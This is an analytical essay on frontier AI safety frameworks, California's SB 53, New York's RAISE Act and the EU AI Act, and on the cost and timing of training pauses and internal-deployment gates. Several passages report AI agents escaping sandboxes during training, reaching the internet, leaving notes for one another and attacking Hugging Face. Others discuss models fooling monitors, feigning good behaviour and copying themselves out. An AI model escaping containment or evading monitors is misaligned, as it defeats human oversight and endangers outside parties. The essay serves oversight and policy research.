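*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which the team adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

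The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median, so a company could improve a great deal by copying its competitors.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
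| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described a similar post in detail.

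Several of the other weaknesses directly affect decisions about whether to proceed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major actions, including pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Many promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance, as happened with Astra. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as promises outsiders can enforce.

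The benchmark is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Some grades are out of date because Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the versions the team assessed. The new versions may not score higher, since the team found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification.

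A more basic limit is that the grades apply to documents. They record whether a commitment is present, which involves some subjective judgement, but not how good it is or whether staff follow it. They can therefore understate or overstate a company's caution. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from most of its staff for a day without any obvious requirement to, while OpenAI reached Critical before making an expected update to its framework. An overall score also shows little about when safeguards must be in place. Two companies could earn the same marks for their safeguards even if one required them before training and the other only before release, by which time a thief could already have copied the weights.

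## What the law requires before release

California can fine a company for breaking its own published safety framework, and New York will be able to do the same from January 2027. Both states made these frameworks compulsory after some companies had started publishing them voluntarily, but left most of the content to the companies.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers catastrophic risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". It defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.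 The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A large developer has three main duties that don't depend on a release:

- It must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, secures unreleased weights, and reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally".
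- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The company must publish a fuller report only when it makes a model available to a third party. Giving Mythos Preview to selected partners would probably meet that condition, but using Model 2 only inside Anthropic would not.

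The Office can read what it receives, but the law gives it no power to approve or stop internal use. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), a company that violates its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so a fine that size is unlikely to stop a company that wants to go ahead. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking their commitments but sets no minimum for what they must commit to, it may encourage vaguer frameworks.

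The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Unauthorised access to weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a theft of its weights would therefore not normally have to report it until somebody had been hurt. By then, the copy might have been out of reach for months.

Because the Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it met these conditions.

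### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

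Most of New York's text matches California's, including the definition of an incident, but the differences mostly make it stricter. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. It can depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries only if a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

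The shorter deadline still starts only at discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its test intrusions, and neither state's deadline would have started during that time.

Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but contains nothing about the model, so the requirement creates a useful register of companies rather than a check before training. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office can also make rules that require further reporting.

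### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and apply once a company places a model on the market. Whether they cover a model that only staff use is a matter of interpretation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, set out an argument that they usually do:

1. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use".
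2. To do real work inside a company, a model generally has to become part of such a system, with tools and connections to infrastructure.
3. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, treats a model built into a system in service as placed on the market.

The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that using a model to develop commercial models would not qualify for this exemption. Their argument that the Act covers internal use is weakest where it relies on a recital, because recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties. Maheshwari and colleagues are more cautious and note that the Act does not explicitly include or exclude internal use.

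The Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act. Signatories must assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and reassess them when a model gets new tools or much more computing power. They must also guard against insiders, including models that might copy themselves to outside systems. Their report on each model must describe how the model is used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Neither state law directly requires companies to report this use.

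Kwon and Casper point out that this detailed report is due only when a company places a model on the market. Before then, European officials mainly see a high-level description of the company's processes. This seems to conflict with the argument from the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due when internal use begins.

| | California | New York | EU |
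|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Risk summaries every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | Risk assessment throughout the model's life; coverage of purely internal models is untested |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
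| Detailed report on the model | When third parties get it | When third parties get it | When the company places it on the market |
| Official approval before internal use | None | None, only registration of the company | No provision found |

### How OpenAI turns these duties into procedure

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's law and the EU Code. Staff test a model and place it in one of three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI has set no tiers for a fourth danger, harmful manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand. Staff then judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If it is, OpenAI may approve the model for "continued development and internal use" as well as for release. The company records why it considers the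 risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning.

Writing down those conditions in advance is good practice because it gives staff a reason to reopen a decision before anything has gone badly wrong. If the risk is too high, the framework rules out deployment until the company adds safeguards, but it doesn't expressly require the company to stop training or existing internal use.

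OpenAI's document also covers internal use more narrowly than the wording of SB 53. The California law requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's document covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for that risk. It would seem not to cover an employee who used an unfiltered model to help design a weapon, although OpenAI's other policies may.

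The framework assigns responsibility for California's law to one OpenAI company and for the EU Code to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the European work. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the EU report needs an update. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but staff may keep using the old model after the new one is released.

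### What regulators still cannot see

Kwon and Casper mainly criticize these rules for assuming a product with a launch date. Both state laws mention "extensive" internal use, but neither defines it. A company could expand access to a model from a few testers to most of its engineers over several weeks without deciding which day extensive use began.

Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, adding tools and connections. By March the system may be able to do much more, yet the company can treat each change as too small to disclose. The company writes the next quarterly summary itself and may mention the difference, but does not have to include the underlying test results. Neither state law provides an independent way to check the summary.

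Officials can ask detailed questions only about models they know exist. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore break the rules with an internal model for years before anyone outside noticed. New York's register lists the companies but not their models.

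In other industries, officials can see what companies are doing earlier. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they test a drug on people. For AI, Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on how a model is used, such as for work the company relies on or work with sensitive infrastructure. The total computing used to run the model would be a simpler trigger and easier for officials to verify, but it may not reflect how dangerous the model is.

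In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might soon be out of date. They accept that the state needs better ways to assess models and fuller information about serious incidents. Their argument is strongest for steps that a company can still undo once the evidence is available.

### A common report and a list of facts

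Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a single format in April 2026 for internal-use reports under all three sets of rules. A company would work through three questions:

1. Is the internal system riskier than anything the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have learned in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
2. Has the previous argument for its safety stopped holding? If so, the company sends the regulator an update within 14 days.
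3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, it sends a new one, in case many small changes have added up.

Each report would consider whether a model, or an employee misusing it, has the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause serious harm. Maheshwari and colleagues expect that, as models improve, the first argument to stop holding will be that a model lacks the means. Arguments about motive should matter most in the long run, but they are hard to support because a model may only be pretending to behave well. The company would also have to present the best arguments against its own conclusions.

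Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. A 14-day deadline counted from that day would have required a report to regulators by 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card. Regulators would have learned of the model much sooner, but they would still have had no say in whether staff began using it.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts to disclose about any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as research, evaluation or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. The list includes:

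- scores on tests of AI research ability, and the share of internal computing that goes to running these models
- the tasks they do, and whether they work for minutes or days without a person steering them
- the safeguards in place, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors
- who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour

These facts would help outsiders judge how much work a company might have to check after a failure. It would also help to know whether the company can trace and remove what a model has contributed to its successors.

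### Secrets and delays

The main objection to such reporting is that it could expose secrets. Figures on computing might reveal a new training run long before release, and rivals might get ideas from a description of how staff use a model. Details of the safeguards could help an intruder, or a misaligned model, bypass them. Charnock and colleagues add that if one company disclosed that it had shifted a lot of computing to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same.

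In response, they propose publishing summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving the details only to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. Maheshwari and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. Both state laws already exempt internal-use reports from public-records requests, and regulators of banks and drug companies routinely handle commercial secrets.

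These measures should answer most of the objection to summaries. They work less well for test data and details of safeguards, because a regulator that holds such material for several companies becomes a target itself. But keeping safeguards secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws in them. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

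Reporting could also slow research. Some of the tests are difficult and expensive, so Charnock and colleagues would require new scores only after a major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Kwon and Casper warn that overly broad rules could discourage useful experiments. Reporting takes staff time, but researchers do not have to wait for an answer, as they would if they needed approval.

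### Proposals that would let a government intervene

California may soon go beyond reporting, though none of the measures described here is law yet. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from November for independent testing at every stage, from training to deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

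Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports two of them, AB 1 and SB 27. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would make companies wait before using a new model for AI research, limit the computing they use for that research, and set minimum spending on safety and security. The government could adjust the limits over time. Mowshowitz acknowledges that SB 27 could seriously slow progress and says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers also want independent auditors stationed inside the companies.

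The proposals would apply at different stages. The 2025 federal bill's ban would apply at release, while the governor's recommendations call for outside testers during training. SB 27 would apply when a company wants to use a finished model to build the next one, a step that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act restricts.

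## Whether the gates come early enough, and what earlier gates cost

Four dates show whether a gate came in time: the first exposure (when a step could first cause harm), the company's first evidence of that harm, the company's decision, and the first public notice. Two cases from 2026 have enough of these dates on record to count the days between them.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Day | OpenAI's research model | Day |
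|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | Internal use begins, 24 February | 0 | Agents reach the internet during training, 26 May | 0 |
| First evidence | 24-hour review, just before internal use | −1 | A team inside OpenAI sees some of the activity, late May | 0–5 |
| Decision | Research leaders approve internal use, 24 February | 0 | Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July | 54 |
| First public notice | Risk update, 7 April | 42 | OpenAI discloses its involvement, 21 July | 56 |

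OpenAI announced its new requirements for training and testing on 18 August, day 84, and published its full report on day 92.

The two companies were slow at different points. OpenAI had evidence almost immediately but took about seven weeks to act on it, then told the public within two days. Anthropic gathered evidence and decided within about a day, but did not tell the public for six weeks. The table also makes Anthropic's early decision look better informed than it was, because the model's worst behaviour appeared only after staff had started using it.

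The number of days depends on which event counts as the first exposure. For theft, the count starts when the first checkpoint worth stealing exists, so 42 days is a minimum for Mythos Preview. Each of OpenAI's figures rises by 14 days if the count starts on 12 May, when its agents left their first note for one another.

### The dispute over the Mythos risk discussion

Anthropic's own policy may have required it to publish sooner. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required a risk discussion when the company publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It also required one for any internal deployment that could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models", including any use for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". For such an internal deployment, Anthropic had to publish the discussion "within 30 days of determining" that the model met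 the description.

*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that the company probably broke the rule on public deployment. Anthropic's system card implies that public deployment had happened by 7 April, when the company announced the model and gave more than 40 additional organisations access. But its launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The policy didn't define public deployment, and it is hard to define it in a way that covers the additional organisations but not the launch partners. The complaint holds if the rule was meant to cover all use outside the company, which is the natural reading because the policy treats internal models separately.

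The second complaint is weaker because the 30 days ran from Anthropic's own determination, and the policy set no deadline for making one. Had they run from the start of internal use, Anthropic would have been 12 days late. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which leaves room to argue about whether the increase was significant. According to the post, Anthropic would probably reply that it was not, and that staff were not using the model for fully autonomous research on a large scale, though this defence does not come from Anthropic. The post calls it unclear whether the rule applied, while Claude Opus 4.6, which helped with the analysis, found a strong case that it did.

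The missing deadline matters more than the 12 days. Anthropic conceded that it "was not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally. A company that has underestimated a model will not determine that it is risky, so the time limit never takes effect in the cases where outsiders most need to know. The post recommends requiring the determination before internal use begins, which would fix this.

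### METR's case against relying on release tests

Under either rule, a discussion held on time could still have come after staff had the model. METR argued in 2025 that companies had copied this timing from the wrong industries. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can also harm people who never use it, and a release test comes too late to prevent theft or internal misuse. METR instead compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which are subject to strict security long before anyone uses them.

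METR still considers release tests necessary, but at a minimum it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well. It also wants them to forecast what a planned model will be able to do, avoid building one their safeguards can't handle, and secure their weights before training anything more powerful.

The events of 2026 support the diagnosis but suggest that the minimum was too low. Anthropic met the minimum with Mythos Preview and still missed the worst behaviour. At OpenAI, meeting it would have come too late because the agents reached the internet during training.

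METR also wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities in models they haven't released, though it accepts that secrecy gives some protection. A thief is less likely to look for a model nobody has heard of. This is a reason to notify a regulator in confidence before telling the public.

### Why an early test can pass the wrong model

Later training can change the result of an early test, because the model is unfinished. One common early measure is pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a gate at the end of pretraining that relied on loss would not have detected the difference.

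Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among ten. Pachocki acknowledges that such limits would miss advances outside pretraining and that companies' figures are hard to compare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limits would be useful but not as good as other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game them. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

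A gate at one stage can also move risk to the next. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Early tests of behaviour have the same weakness as early tests of ability. Serious unauthorised communication rose during the training of OpenAI's research model, so an early checkpoint could have passed a sound test for it, and that result would have been weak evidence about the model that later attacked Hugging Face.

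### Margins, forecasts, repeated tests and provisional access

A company can allow for later improvement by setting the limit at an early gate below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 100 is dangerous and that training after the gate adds 20 points on average. The gain varies from model to model along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6. To keep the chance of a borderline model crossing 100 to 5%, the company needs a margin of:

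20 + 1.645 × 6 ≈ 30 points

Only checkpoints that score 70 or less can pass. With a margin of 20, which covers just the average gain, a checkpoint at the limit would have a 50% chance of becoming dangerous. But the larger margin also stops many models that would have stayed harmless. A checkpoint that scores 74 would fail, although it has an 84% chance of finishing below 100.

If the company could predict the gain twice as accurately, with a standard deviation of 3, the margin would shrink to about 25 points. But forecasts are least reliable for the models that matter most. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted, so a margin based on that trend would have been too small.

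Repeated tests reduce the need to forecast. If the 20 points came evenly over a 50-day run, testing every five days would leave at most about two points of progress unmeasured between tests. The company would still need some margin for errors in the tests and for abilities that testers don't yet know how to draw out. Each test with tools also carries a risk of escape, so the safety of frequent testing depends on the sandbox.

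The fourth remedy is provisional access, in which an approval covers one checkpoint, for certain tasks and a limited time. The approval lapses when the checkpoint or tasks change or the time runs out. Under this rule, each version of Mythos Preview that staff used after the February review would have needed at least a short repeat of that review.

OpenAI did something similar for kinds of work after the Hugging Face incident. It first paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. As OpenAI described in August, it then restored a more limited way of running code and examined each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls while others needed more changes, and safety and alignment work had priority in the move to the more secure systems. OpenAI improvised this arrangement in an emergency, but a company could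 use the same order for any new model, opening the safest uses first and the rest only when evidence supports it.

### What pauses and monitoring cost

These precautions delayed OpenAI's work considerably. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, with no published restart date. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

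OpenAI had to stop frontier AI training again in September, after another model reached the internet. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart in late October.

Monitoring may slow development more than the pauses in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to inference, the computing used to run a model. With a fixed supply of chips, this cuts the work a company can run by about 17%, because 20 of every 120 units of computing go to the monitors. If inference were the only limit on a training run, a 100-day run would take 120 days, and the extra 20 days would recur with every run.

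The actual slowdown is probably smaller, since training also uses computing power to adjust the weights, and a company can buy more chips. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Still, the estimate helps explain why companies are tempted to monitor selectively. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor all other work with tools. The tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion were among the work it did not monitor.

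Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. This is the largest sacrifice it has announced. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that lead.

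Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that such a public statement would be risky to fake because an employee could expose it. Outsiders can't tell from an announcement whether the delay was real, but the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might be able to.

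### Why six weeks became two or three days

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that pretraining stops for six weeks while other research and development continues. It comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which relates AI's abilities to effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods that use it. The model also allows AI to speed up the research that improves those methods.

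Most of the result comes from research continuing during the delay. As an invented example, suppose the delayed model would make research 6% faster than the model staff already have. A 42-day delay would then lose the company 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research. METR's finding that AI nearly doubles Anthropic's pace compares working with AI to working without it, whereas staff still have the older models during the delay.

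The delayed run also benefits from what researchers learn in the meantime. If better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 11% less computing. A 100-day run would then take about 89 days, recovering 11 of the 42 days lost.

Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It would be much too low if the next model were a large leap. If a model that made research 50% faster arrived six weeks late, the company would lose 21 days of work at the old speed, which would take 14 days to make up at the new speed. The delay would also be longer if researchers needed the large run to learn what to try next.

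Other estimates based on the AI Futures Project's work show a larger effect from measures that stay in force. These estimates use different end points, so only the rough sizes of the effects are comparable.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
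| 60-day wait before each new model helps with research | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Limit of 15% of computing for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The two waiting periods come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A wait can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to every new model. But Gould and Bostock point out that neither wait would provide the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the limit on computing would come closer. It works directly on research, which the other measures mostly leave alone. Larsen and Dean still think a year's delay would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

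### Time for safeguards and delay to the field

The small figure is a fair reason to criticise the six-week delay as a way to slow AI development, but a much weaker reason to criticise it as a gate. The delay gives Anthropic's security staff six full weeks before the new weights exist, however fast research moves elsewhere. Any defence they finish in that time protects the weights from the first useful checkpoint onward. A slowdown of the whole field would also give defenders and governments more time, but would not by itself secure one company's servers.

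How the company uses a pause therefore matters more than how long it lasts. OpenAI spent part of its pause in the autumn having its strongest models attack its new containment, which is a far better way to find weaknesses than discovering them during a training run. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these agents looked for ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

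The safeguards introduced in August shortened the time between exposure and decision, though they did not prevent the escape on 20 September. After that escape, the job ran for about two and a half hours, compared with 54 days in the earlier case.

Six weeks is probably too short for Anthropic to finish its remaining security work. Its deadline for most of its planned security improvements is 1 July 2027, so a training run that begins in January could produce valuable checkpoints months before the defences are complete. If the next model needs those improvements, the gate should stay closed until they are ready, and the January date is only a guess at when that will be.

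### The argument from competition

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On this view, a careful company that waits too long loses the lead to a less careful one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives illustrative odds of 80% that things go well if the careful company leads and 60% if someone else does.

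Those odds can also show when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a pause would raise the careful company's chance of success from 80% to 82%, but with probability *q* it would lose the lead. Pausing is better if:

0.82 × (1 − *q*) + 0.60 × *q* > 0.80

This holds as long as *q* is below about 9%. A long pause might well fail that test, but a six-week delay to one training run could pass it, particularly if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay sets progress back by only days. That estimate suggests the delay would do little to slow the field, but also little to set back the company. Anthropic would still lose several weeks of sales from a new product, and Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages. But lost sales are a weaker reason to skip a safety gate than the danger of an authoritarian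 state taking the lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. He is less convinced by Anthropic's "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company can move its rivals towards better safety practices. Amodei says rivals become interested in a practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's lead also makes rivals race faster, and that even Anthropic's own standards are woefully inadequate.

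Lifland goes further and recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so no company could do it alone. His argument and Amodei's apply mainly to pauses of that length. A company could pause for two weeks to seal a sandbox without an international agreement.

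Companies could reduce the competitive penalty by stopping together. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had already proposed a procedure. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. Everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

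Such a system depends on prompt notice. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. If OpenAI had recognised and reported the first escape in late May, Anthropic could have begun that search almost two months earlier.
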